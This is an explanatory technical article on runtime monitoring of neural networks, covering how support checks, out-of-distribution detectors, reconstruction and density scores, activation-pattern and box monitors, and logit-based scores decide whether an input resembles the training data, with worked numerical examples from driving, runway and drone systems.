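# Checking whether inputs lie within a neural network's support, and using neural networks as runtime monitors

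## What is a network's support, and what does a runtime monitor do?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Once trained, it returns an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike any of the examples. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to a class of object. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of driving images with a fixed list of classes that doesn't include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network still assigns its pixels to some class on the list, which is bound to be wrong.

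Engineers have two safeguards against this while a system runs. A support check tests whether each new input lies in the region that the training data covered. A runtime monitor observes the system and raises an alarm when its measurements indicate an unsafe or unreliable state. The monitor may be a trained neural network, and it can use a support check as its test.

The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for either. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, works through a small case that makes the reason visible. Take two classes whose members differ in a single number x, and let x follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) in each class, with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and the same width σ. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an input belongs to class 1:

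P(class 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), where a = wx + w₀ and w = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ²

A network with one layer can represent this function exactly. If the centres are at 1 and −1, σ is 1 and the classes are equally common, then a = 2x. The output is 50% at x = 0 and 88% at x = 1. At x = 10 it is within about two parts in a billion of 100%, although 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer centre and almost no training examples will fall there. The formula compares the two classes and has no term for the possibility that x fits neither. Bishop also describes the reject option, where a system doesn't classify an input if the largest class probability is below a threshold. That rule rejects x = 0, where the classes overlap, but still classifies x = 10.

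### The support of a training distribution

The support of a probability distribution P is the smallest closed set of inputs that has probability one under P. Equivalently, an input belongs to the support if every ball around it, however small, has positive probability:

supp(P) = { x : P(B(x, r)) > 0 for every r > 0 }

Here B(x, r) is the set of inputs within distance r of x. The support is everywhere training examples could appear. "A network's support" is short for the support of its training distribution, so it does not depend on the weights. Two networks trained on data from the same source have the same support, even if their designs differ.

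Standard training minimises the average error on the training examples. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this fits the function on the training support and gives no prior reason to expect good outputs elsewhere. Whether outputs outside the support are actually wrong depends on the task. In *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, Nzoyem (2026) fitted a standard network to a noisy cosine curve and measured a mean squared error of 0.00021 inside the training range and 2.3672 outside it. On readings from air-quality sensors, the same kind of network had a slightly lower error outside the range (0.2284) than inside it (0.3175).

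The formal definition is awkward to apply. A Gaussian gives every interval positive probability, so x = 10 in Bishop's example lies inside the support by this definition. We also observe only a finite sample from P, which leaves the boundary open to interpretation. Nzoyem takes the support to be the range that the training points cover. *Support vector method for novelty detection* (2000) instead estimates a "simple" region that a new point from P falls outside with a probability fixed in advance, say 1%. In practice, support checks estimate some region of this sort, and their results depend on which region the designer chose.

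Checking each feature's range separately can miss inputs outside the support when features are correlated. Suppose a network receives a car's speed and braking distance, and all the training data come from dry roads, where the brakes slow the car by about 7 metres per second every second. The braking distance in metres is then the square of the speed divided by 14, which is about 7 metres at 10 metres per second and 64 metres at 30 metres per second. If an input has a speed of 10 metres per second and a braking distance of 64 metres, both values are in range, but the combination never occurred in training. A car on ice would produce roughly this combination, so a check should catch it.

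In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call an input out-of-combination when each of its two features lies within the support of its own distribution, but the pair may lie outside the support of the joint distribution. They prove that a network can handle unseen combinations if the problem's structure and the combinations covered by the training data meet certain conditions. They warn that without such conditions, the task may be as hard as any other extrapolation. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on a similar distinction and requires every element of a scene, but not every arrangement of those elements, to appear somewhere in training.

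### Support, training distribution, design domain and model scope

Three other regions are easy to mistake for the support. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that help distinguish them, for a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The network was trained only on synthetic images. The images in the table are invented to fit that setting.

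| Region | What fixes it | A runway image inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Which images the training source can produce at all | A synthetic image with the aircraft banked at almost 10°, rare in training but possible |
| In-distribution data | The training source, including how often it produces each kind of image | A new synthetic image, with position and bank angle drawn at the same rates as in training |
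| Operational design domain (ODD) | A written list of conditions under which the system is designed to work | A real photograph from a normal approach in clear daylight |
| Model scope | Whether this particular network's output is acceptably correct | An image in fog in which the network still finds the runway |

The difference between the first two rows shows up over many inputs. If an aircraft sent only steeply banked images, each image would lie within the support, but the images together would not follow the training distribution. Engineers who maintain deployed systems call this kind of change data drift. According to Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, they often track drift in place of accuracy because the correct answers are seldom available while the system runs.

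An ODD is a document, so people can read and argue about it. The one for the runway task requires distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, clear daylight and a position inside a "landing cone". The cone covers positions between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 4° to either side, with limits on the angle of descent and on roll, pitch and yaw. By contrast, determining the model scope would require knowing the right answer for every possible image, and two networks with the same training data would still have different scopes.

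In-distribution data always lie inside the support, since both come from the same training source. The definitions do not tie the ODD or the model scope to either of them. Training images can fall outside the ODD, and a network can fail on familiar images or succeed on unfamiliar ones. Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution region inside the ODD because developers generally collect training data to represent an ODD written beforehand, as safety authorities recommend. They also draw the model scope inside the ODD, since a system should never act on images from outside it, so their diagram omits the fog image in the table. Both placements are conventions, and the first did not hold for their own data. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside the landing cone, and they discarded the rest before training.

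### Three kinds of monitor

These regions let us classify monitors by what each is meant to reject. An ODD monitor rejects inputs from outside the written conditions. It usually applies explicit rules to data from extra sensors, so engineers can verify it much like other software. In the runway system, it compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. It would not detect fog, because the dataset does not record the weather.

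An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects inputs that do not resemble the training data. In this scheme, it may use only the input and data that accompany it. The runway version measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges, and rejects the image if any one of the four is extreme compared with the training images. This is the feature-by-feature shortcut again, so the monitor would accept an image with four ordinary values even if their combination were unlike any in the training images. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the method is simple and one-dimensional.

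The third category is the out-of-model-scope monitor, which checks for signs that the network is failing. It reads either the network's internal activations (the values its units compute before the output) or the output itself. Dario and colleagues argue that much of what the literature calls OOD detection belongs here, because an odd activation may come from an unfamiliar input or from the network mishandling a familiar one, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which. They would therefore judge such a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs. Their argument seems sound, though the older label is still widely used.

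### From signal to response

Runtime monitors were in use before they were applied to neural networks. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. A monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects, and intervenes when the gap is too small. If a camera and a neural network replace the laser, nobody can write such a direct rule, so designers rely on indirect signals. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that run alongside a network without altering it and observe its inputs, internal layers or outputs.

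A monitor turns the signal it observes into a score, compares the score with a threshold and triggers a response. In an early example, *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau trained a small driving network to steer from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels and to reproduce each image on a second set of outputs. Because the network had few internal units, it learned to encode only what was common in its training images, such as the edges of a one-lane road. The signal was the original image and its reproduction, and the score, called the reconstruction error, was one minus the correlation between them. On a stretch where a one-lane path became a two-lane street, the reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. This is a strong correlation, but it was measured over only a quarter mile. Pomerleau attributes the method's success to the small network and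 its narrow training.

Pomerleau's vehicle drove faster as the error fell, but a monitor that raises an alarm needs a threshold. Designers usually set it on a calibration set of familiar examples kept out of training, since a network tends to fit the examples it learned from better than new ones. False alarms accumulate when a monitor makes several checks. If each of the four image properties in the runway monitor ruled out 1% of familiar images, and the four varied independently, the monitor would reject about 4% of them. After an alarm, the system may discard the output or switch to a simpler or safer fallback behaviour.

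### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a failure to raise one when something is wrong. Suppose ten inputs have scores from 1 to 10, with higher scores meant to indicate less familiar inputs. The five familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the five unfamiliar ones score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. If the alarm goes off at 6 or above, there is one false alarm (the familiar input at 8) and one miss (the unfamiliar input at 4). Lowering the threshold to 4 removes the miss but adds a second false alarm (the familiar input at 5).

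AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one. Here the unfamiliar input scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the error rate on one class when the threshold is set so that the detector classifies 95% of the other class correctly. With only five inputs in a class, reaching 95% requires classifying all five correctly. To catch every unfamiliar input, the threshold has to drop to 4, which causes false alarms on 2 of the 5 familiar inputs, or 40%. To accept every familiar input, the threshold has to rise above 8, and the detector then misses 3 of the 5 unfamiliar inputs, or 60%. Both error rates are called FPR95, so a reported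 value is hard to interpret without knowing which class was held at 95%.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that a score tends to rank inputs in the wrong order. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) reports this for a tree-shaped classifier with a built-in ignorance score. On seven datasets with test inputs from outside the training ranges, the score's AUROC was 0.23, so the classifier usually got a lower ignorance score on those inputs than on familiar ones, much as Bishop's formula gives its highest confidence at x = 10. Adding a gate that fades out the classifier's rules outside the training ranges raised the AUROC to 0.99 and barely changed accuracy on familiar data. The test covered only out-of-range inputs, and the paper warns that the score may still miss new classes whose features fall within the training ranges.

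None of these measures accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose that one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, and that the detector with its threshold at 6 still catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 20% of familiar ones. Over ten thousand inputs, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones.

### Networks that are checked and networks that check

The runway detector is a monitored network, meaning that other components observe it. A neural monitor is a trained network that does the observing, for instance one that learns from past failures to predict new ones. Pomerleau's network was both, since it used the same internal units to steer and to reproduce the image. A neural monitor also learns from examples, so it has its own support, and outside that support neither an alarm nor the absence of one is warranted. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection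 in Dynamic Systems* (1993) deals with a version of this problem in classifiers that diagnose faults in machinery. Such a classifier learns only the faults in its training data. One remedy he describes is to pair it with a model of each input's probability, to allow for unknown kinds of fault.

In the 1990s this work was called novelty detection. Industrial applications were being held back because it was hard to show that a network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of error, proposed a measure of novelty and tried it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) modelled the "normal" states of a system as a mixture of Gaussians and used departures from the model to find epileptic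 seizures in medical recordings. The support vector method of 2000 replaced the model of probabilities with a boundary around the familiar region. By 2018 researchers were using activity inside the network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that stores the activation patterns produced by the training data and warns when a new input's pattern resembles none of them.

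## How can a new input be compared with the training data?

A support check summarizes the training data, for example as a list of ranges or a set of stored patterns, and compares each new input with that summary while the system runs. Designers can base the comparison on the input itself, the activations inside the network or the network's outputs. That choice largely determines how many computing resources the check needs and which unfamiliar inputs it misses.

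### Ranges and image properties

The simplest summary of the training data is a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people (represented by puppets) on the landing pad, and the drone had to abort its landing if there were any. The check required a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of its normal position and a location inside a marked part of the airfield.

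These limits exist because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, and motion can blur the picture at higher speeds. The team set the values using the available training data and engineering judgement. The drone could fly up to 100 metres high and at 15 metres per second, so it could exceed the detector's limits during a normal flight.

Height and speed don't reveal what the camera recorded, so the team also measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. Entropy has a standard formula, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness level i:

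H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and an image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1. Torens and colleagues applied two sets of limits to these properties. Fixed limits removed images that were too dark or too blurred for any purpose. Limits from the training distribution removed images that might be clear but had values unlike those in training. The runway system of Dario and colleagues also uses limits from the training distribution, which it learns as quantile intervals, such as the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training images.

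Such a check stores a handful of numbers and needs one pass over the pixels. It is also easy to fool, because turning a training image upside down leaves all four properties practically the same, although the network may never have been trained on an upside-down scene. Separate limits also ignore combinations, as with the car's speed and braking distance. Torens and colleagues quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of an operational design domain, which allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. That helps when engineers know which quantities are related, but nobody has such a rule for the pixels of a street scene.

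### Reconstruction error

Pomerleau's driving network reproduced its own camera image, and the quality of the copy served as a measure of familiarity. An autoencoder is a network that does only this. An encoder E compresses the input into a few numbers, a decoder D expands them again, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. A common score is the squared difference:

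r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

After training, the designer keeps the weights of both parts and runs each part once on every input. The score can therefore depend on an image's content as well as its overall brightness, but computing it requires running another network.

An autoencoder can reconstruct an input perfectly even when the input is far from the training data. Suppose each training point has two equal coordinates, as in (1, 1) and (3, 3). An autoencoder that compresses each point to a single number can learn to move any input to the nearest point on the line where the coordinates are equal. It returns (3, 3) unchanged and turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), for a squared error of 2. But it also returns (100, 100) unchanged, so the error is zero for a point far beyond the training data.

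Checking the compressed number would detect the point, because that number is also far outside its usual range. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Asad and colleagues that checks both the reconstruction error and the distribution of the compressed values. The design detected unfamiliar images on three standard image collections.

### Density models

Bishop's 1994 novelty detector took the more direct approach of estimating the training data's probability density p(x) and treating inputs with low density as novel. It scores each input by −log p(x) and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

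For images, researchers now estimate the density with deep generative models, which are large networks trained to make their own training images as probable as possible. One type, the normalising flow, applies a reversible function f that turns each image into simple random noise z. Since the density of the noise is known, the density of the image follows exactly:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where z = f(x)

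The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The designer stores the whole generative model and evaluates it on every input, which can take as many computing resources as running the monitored network.

Such a model can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and so on, and then tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The models assigned higher densities to the house numbers. This happened with normalising flows and with two other common types of generative model. A monitor that rejects low-density images would have rejected the familiar kind of photograph before the house numbers.

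A Gaussian in many dimensions shows how this can happen. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If each number independently followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density would be highest for a blank image, in which every number is 0. Yet random images from this distribution would almost never resemble it. Their squared distance from the blank image would average 3,072, so nearly all of them would lie about 55 units away from it. Their log density would be 1,536 lower than the blank image's on average.

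Real images are more complicated, but Nalisnick and colleagues gave a related explanation. They showed that the location and variance of the two datasets, together with the curvature of the model, could explain the difference in density. Data that vary little and lie close to the centre of the training data can receive a high density even if they depict something else.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) connected the failure to how simple an image is. In the datasets it examined, simple images always received the highest densities and complex ones tended to receive the lowest. The paper corrects for this by comparing −log p(x) with the number of bits that an ordinary compression program needs for the same image, so that a blank image doesn't score as familiar merely because it is easy to describe. The paper reports that this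 score worked about as well as or better than the best detectors of the time in tests with 12 datasets and two kinds of generative model.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) approaches the same failure through entropy. If the inputs come from some distribution Q, their average log density under the model p is

average of log p(x) = −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p)

H(Q), the entropy of the inputs, measures how varied they are. KL(Q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits them. A model of dogs and trucks fits house numbers badly, which lowers the average. But house numbers are also less varied than the photographs, which raises the average, and this second effect can be larger. I find this account the most helpful because it also predicts the complexity result.

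Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, changed the test instead of the density. Familiar inputs should have a density close to the usual one, so a density that is unusually high is as suspicious as one that is unusually low. With Ĥ as the average of −log p(x) over the training images, a check for a single input raises an alarm when

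|−log p(x) − Ĥ| > ε

This test rejects the blank image. In experiments, it detected the unfamiliar dataset in several of the hard cases from 2018, but not all. It can still accept an input that is very different from anything in the training data. In the Gaussian example, an image with one number at 55.4 and all the others at 0 is as far from the centre as a typical image, so it has a typical density and passes.

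### On/off patterns

A check on activations uses features that the monitored network has already computed. Cheng and colleagues' monitor records which units in a layer are active. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. The monitor writes 1 for a positive value and 0 otherwise, so a layer of 40 units produces a 40-bit pattern. Cheng and colleagues chose layers near the output, where units tend to respond more to larger features of an image and less to individual pixels.

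After training, the designer runs the training images through the network again and stores the patterns of those it classifies correctly, with a separate set for each class. For a new input, the monitor takes the predicted class and looks for the new pattern in that class's set. Requiring an exact match would cause many false alarms, so it also accepts patterns within a small Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two patterns differ. The accepted set for class c is

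Z(c, γ) = { p : p differs from some stored pattern of class c in at most γ positions }

If the only stored pattern is 001, then γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. The set grows quickly. With 40 units and γ = 2, each stored pattern adds 820 others.

A binary decision diagram keeps this manageable. It is a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions, one for each unit, in which patterns share branches where possible. A lookup takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns the diagram contains. Building the diagram is harder, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 units. In larger layers, they monitor only the units that most affect the predicted class's score.

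They tested the monitor on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on German traffic signs. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the experiment measured whether warnings coincided with mistakes on familiar data. On the digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of images. The results depended heavily on γ:

| γ | Images that triggered a warning | Warnings where the network was wrong | Share of all mistakes caught |
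|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | about 16% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Warnings at γ = 2 are rare and fairly informative, as Cheng and colleagues emphasise, but the monitor misses about five in six mistakes at that setting. For traffic signs, they monitored only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 units. Warnings fell from 32.92% of images at γ = 0 to 4.58% at γ = 3, where just over half of the warnings coincided with a mistake.

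Reducing each activation to one bit also discards its size. If a unit's activation was always between 0.1 and 1 in training and reaches 100 on a new input, its bit is still 1.

### Boxes around activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, kept the activation values. For a group of training inputs, their monitor stores the smallest and largest value of each neuron. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron:

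B = [min h₁, max h₁] × [min h₂, max h₂] × … × [min h_d, max h_d]

Here hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and d is the number of neurons. A new input passes if all its activations lie within their ranges.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. Two neurons produce these activations for five training inputs:

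(0.1, 1.0), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2)

The first neuron ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0, so a single box around all five points is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. The monitor accepts a new input with activations (0.7, 0.8) because both values are in range. But both neurons are high for this input, whereas in training the second was high only when the first was low.

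A clustering algorithm can separate the three points on the left from the two on the right. Each group then gets its own box:

- [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] for the three points on the left
- [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3] for the two on the right

The new point is outside the left box because 0.7 is above 0.2, and outside the right box because 0.8 is above 0.3, so the monitor rejects it. To measure how much empty space the clustering removes, Wu and colleagues divide the original box into a grid of 25 cells. The two smaller boxes touch 7 of them, or 28%. More clusters would remove more empty space, but with one cluster per training point, the boxes would shrink to single points and the monitor would reject almost every new input.

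Henzinger and colleagues group the activations of each class with k-means, an algorithm that assigns points to the nearest of k centres. They increase k until another cluster brings little improvement. As with the patterns, they use only correctly classified training images, and at runtime the monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class. If it monitors several layers, all of them must accept the input. A box stores two numbers per neuron, however many images went into it, and checking a point against it takes two comparisons per neuron.

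In their original test, they trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. The datasets were MNIST, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On MNIST, clustering took nearly 160 seconds, creating the boxes for four layers took about 8 seconds, and checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds. The pattern monitor took 17 seconds to check the same images using a single layer, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

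False alarms were a problem where training data were scarce. The traffic sign collection had fewer than 1,000 images per class, and the boxes didn't cover enough of the familiar activations, so Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and enlarged each box by 10%. They also tried including test images from the familiar classes when building the boxes, which removed the false alarms and often barely affected the detection of new classes. A deployed system wouldn't have its future inputs in advance, but the result suggests that more training data would help.

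They also tried balls and octagons. Balls were too coarse because a ball has the same radius for every neuron. Octagons, which add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, fit the data more tightly but took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. Boxes on four layers detected more new classes than octagons on one layer and raised fewer false alarms.

A novel input can still land inside a box. Wu and colleagues therefore build additional boxes from the inputs that the network misclassified. If a new input falls only in a box of correct decisions, the monitor accepts it. If it falls in boxes of both kinds, the monitor reports uncertainty. Frequent overlap between the two kinds also shows that this layer doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well.

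### Allowing for small changes in the input

Boxes and patterns cover only the activations seen in training, so a slight change in lighting can push an activation just past its limit. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where the monitor raised too many false alarms.

His solution is to store a range for each training input instead of a single value. For a permitted change of at most Δ in every input number, he calculates a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ that neuron j cannot exceed. Consider a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ and has the value 0.6 for some training input. If each x can change by 0.05, the neuron can change by at most (2 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.15, so the range is 0.45 to 0.75. Repeating this from layer to layer gives limits for the monitored layer, although they can be wider than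 necessary. The box then becomes

Lⱼ = smallest lⱼ over the training inputs, Uⱼ = largest uⱼ over the training inputs

For an on/off pattern, a neuron whose range includes the switching point can be 0 or 1. The designer does this work in advance, so the check takes no longer at runtime. Any input within Δ of a training input is certain to pass.

In the laboratory, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs. At ten images a second, that would mean one every 80 seconds instead of one every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, but he describes the evaluation as preliminary and gives no detection figures. Attackers can sometimes make a network fail by changing an image very slightly, and the monitor is also guaranteed to accept a training image changed in this way if the change is smaller than Δ.

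### Gaussians, distances and neighbours

A box depends on the most extreme training inputs, so a single odd image can widen it. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, use the average and the spread instead. For each class c and neuron j, they store the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation and check whether a new value lies in

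[μ(c, j) − kσ(c, j), μ(c, j) + kσ(c, j)]

With k = 2, the range contains about 95% of a neuron's values on familiar inputs if those values follow a bell curve. Requiring every neuron to be in range would be too strict, because if 40 neurons varied independently, all of them would be in range for only about 13% of familiar inputs. The monitor therefore counts the neurons in range and raises an alarm if there are too few.

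At similar false alarm rates, this monitor mostly matched or beat the box monitor on the same four datasets, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it detected 44.6% of unfamiliar digits when it used the fifth of eight layers and 73.5% when it used the eighth. This fits the usual preference for late layers, but Schotschneider and colleagues describe work by Yatbaz and colleagues on detecting objects in laser scans, where earlier layers were better at revealing missed objects.

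Street scenes required another change because one image can contain a car, a pedestrian and a cyclist, so it has no single class. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) store one range per neuron for all images together. They also replace the hand-picked threshold with a comparison to a calibration set of 100 images. If 3 of these have at least as many neurons out of range as the new image, its score is 0.03, and a low score triggers the alarm.

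Separate ranges still ignore how neurons vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. As Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, explain, the standard version stores the mean activation vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The matrix records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. For a new activation vector h, the score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

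M(h) = min over c of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

A step of a given length adds more to this distance in directions where the training data vary less. The method assumes that each class forms a single cloud of points and that all the clouds have a similar shape.

Nearest-neighbour checks store the activation vectors of the training inputs and score a new input by the distance from its vector to the kth closest stored vector. They require no assumption about the shape the training vectors form. However, the memory they need grows with the dataset, and every new input requires a search through the stored vectors.

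The table uses the five points from the box example to compare these checks. It applies each check to the points (0.7, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.56). The second point is the average of the five and lies in the gap between the two groups. The threshold for each of the two distances is the largest value among the training points, and the nearest-neighbour check uses k = 1. The storage column assumes a layer of 40 neurons, ten classes and 60,000 training images.

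| Check | Storage | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | Up to 60,000 patterns of 40 bits | Accept | Accept |
| One box per class | 800 numbers | Accept | Accept |
| Two boxes per class | 1,600 numbers | Reject | Reject |
| Gaussian range per neuron, k = 2 | 800 numbers | Accept | Accept |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1,220 numbers | Reject (2.27; limit 1.80) | Accept (0; limit 1.80) |
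| Nearest neighbour | 2,400,000 numbers | Reject (0.50; limit 0.41) | Accept (0.31; limit 0.41) |

The Mahalanobis distance flags the point where both neurons are high, without any clustering. But it gives the average the best possible score, although no training point is close to it. The nearest-neighbour check also accepts the average. The two points on the right are 0.41 apart, so the threshold has to be at least 0.41, which is large enough to accept a point in the gap. Thousands of training points would fill in the groups and allow a lower threshold.

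Clustering doesn't help every method. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, calculated separate Gaussian ranges for each cluster and tested them on a CIFAR-10 network's mistakes. With thresholds that accepted 90% of correctly classified familiar images, the monitor caught 21.7% of the mistakes on familiar images, compared with 10.8% for the earlier Gaussian monitor. But three clusters reduced the share caught from 24.2% to 16.2% for a Gaussian that already modelled how neurons vary together. This may be because each cluster has fewer examples for estimating a large covariance matrix.

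### Scores from the output

The cheapest checks use only the network's final scores, called logits. A classifier with logits z₁ to z_n usually converts them into values that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these values, and the check rejects an input if this probability falls below a threshold. The designer only has to store the threshold, because the network already calculates the probabilities. This is Bishop's reject option, and it has the same weakness. When Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and showed it a fourth, most of the new images also received a value close to 1 for one of the known classes. They had to set the threshold at 0.9 or 0.99 to reject a substantial number of them, and the check still did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes.

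Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. The pairs (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give 88% for the first class, because only the difference matters. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps this information:

E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a scaling constant, often set to 1. With T = 1, the energies of the two pairs are −2.13 and −12.13. Lower energy is meant to indicate a more familiar input, on the assumption that familiar inputs produce larger logits.

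Bishop's two-class example shows that this assumption can fail. A network with logits x and −x reproduces his formula exactly. Its energy falls from −1.13 at x = 1 to −10 at x = 10, so the remote input counts as more familiar under the energy score too. Training may keep a deep network's logits small far from the data, but the formula doesn't ensure it.

### Changes in design since 2025

Recent work on boxes has replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. This was needed because a strict box would raise far too many false alarms. If a cluster contains 500 training inputs, a new input from the same source has a 2 in 501 chance of falling outside any given neuron's range. With 1,000 monitored values, we should expect about four to be out of range even for a familiar input.

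Yahiaoui and colleagues count the values outside each box and take the smallest count among the boxes of the predicted class:

A(x) = min over boxes of the number of monitored values outside their range

In the two-neuron example, the point (0.7, 0.8) scores 1 because each box would include it if one limit were relaxed. The point (2, 2) scores 2. A designer can then choose how many violations to tolerate, though the count doesn't show how far a value is outside a limit.

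The method also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same feature detector at every position in an image. Storing a range for each position would cause alarms whenever a familiar object moved sideways, so the method stores three values for each detector: its lowest response, its highest response and the share of positions where it is active. It forms clusters from simpler information than it uses for the boxes. In fully connected networks, it clusters inputs by the Hamming distance between their on/off patterns, the same representation used in 2018.

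The runway system built by Dario and colleagues first checks the aircraft's position against the landing cone, then checks the four image properties, and finally uses a box monitor to check the network's activations. This fits the conclusion of Schotschneider and colleagues that no single monitor covers every risk. In their assessment, input checks work for obvious anomalies but less well for subtler ones, while activation checks give more insight but often need more computing power.

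Researchers have also fitted density models to a network's features instead of raw pixels. Keser et al. (2025) pass the camera images in the monitored network's training data through a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on broad collections of images, and model the density of the resulting features. The monitor doesn't need access to the monitored network's activations, so engineers could use it with different networks. However, it depends on the foundation model producing different features for familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

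*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) measures how quickly activations rise and fall across each layer (their frequency), calculates the difference between consecutive layers, and gives such measurements to a small network that predicts mistakes. The difference was only 1.9% larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Over three training runs on CIFAR-10, the predictor's AUROC was 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so one run did no better than guessing. Removing the frequency measurements from the first run raised its AUROC to 0.96. The variants trained for different lengths of time, which makes the comparison uncertain, but it gives little reason to think that the predictor worked because of the proposed signal.

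## What can be proved about such a check?

A designer can bound a support check's false-alarm rate from familiar data alone, but bounding its miss rate takes an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and A the region that the check accepts. Then

false-alarm rate = P(x outside A), miss rate = Q(x inside A)

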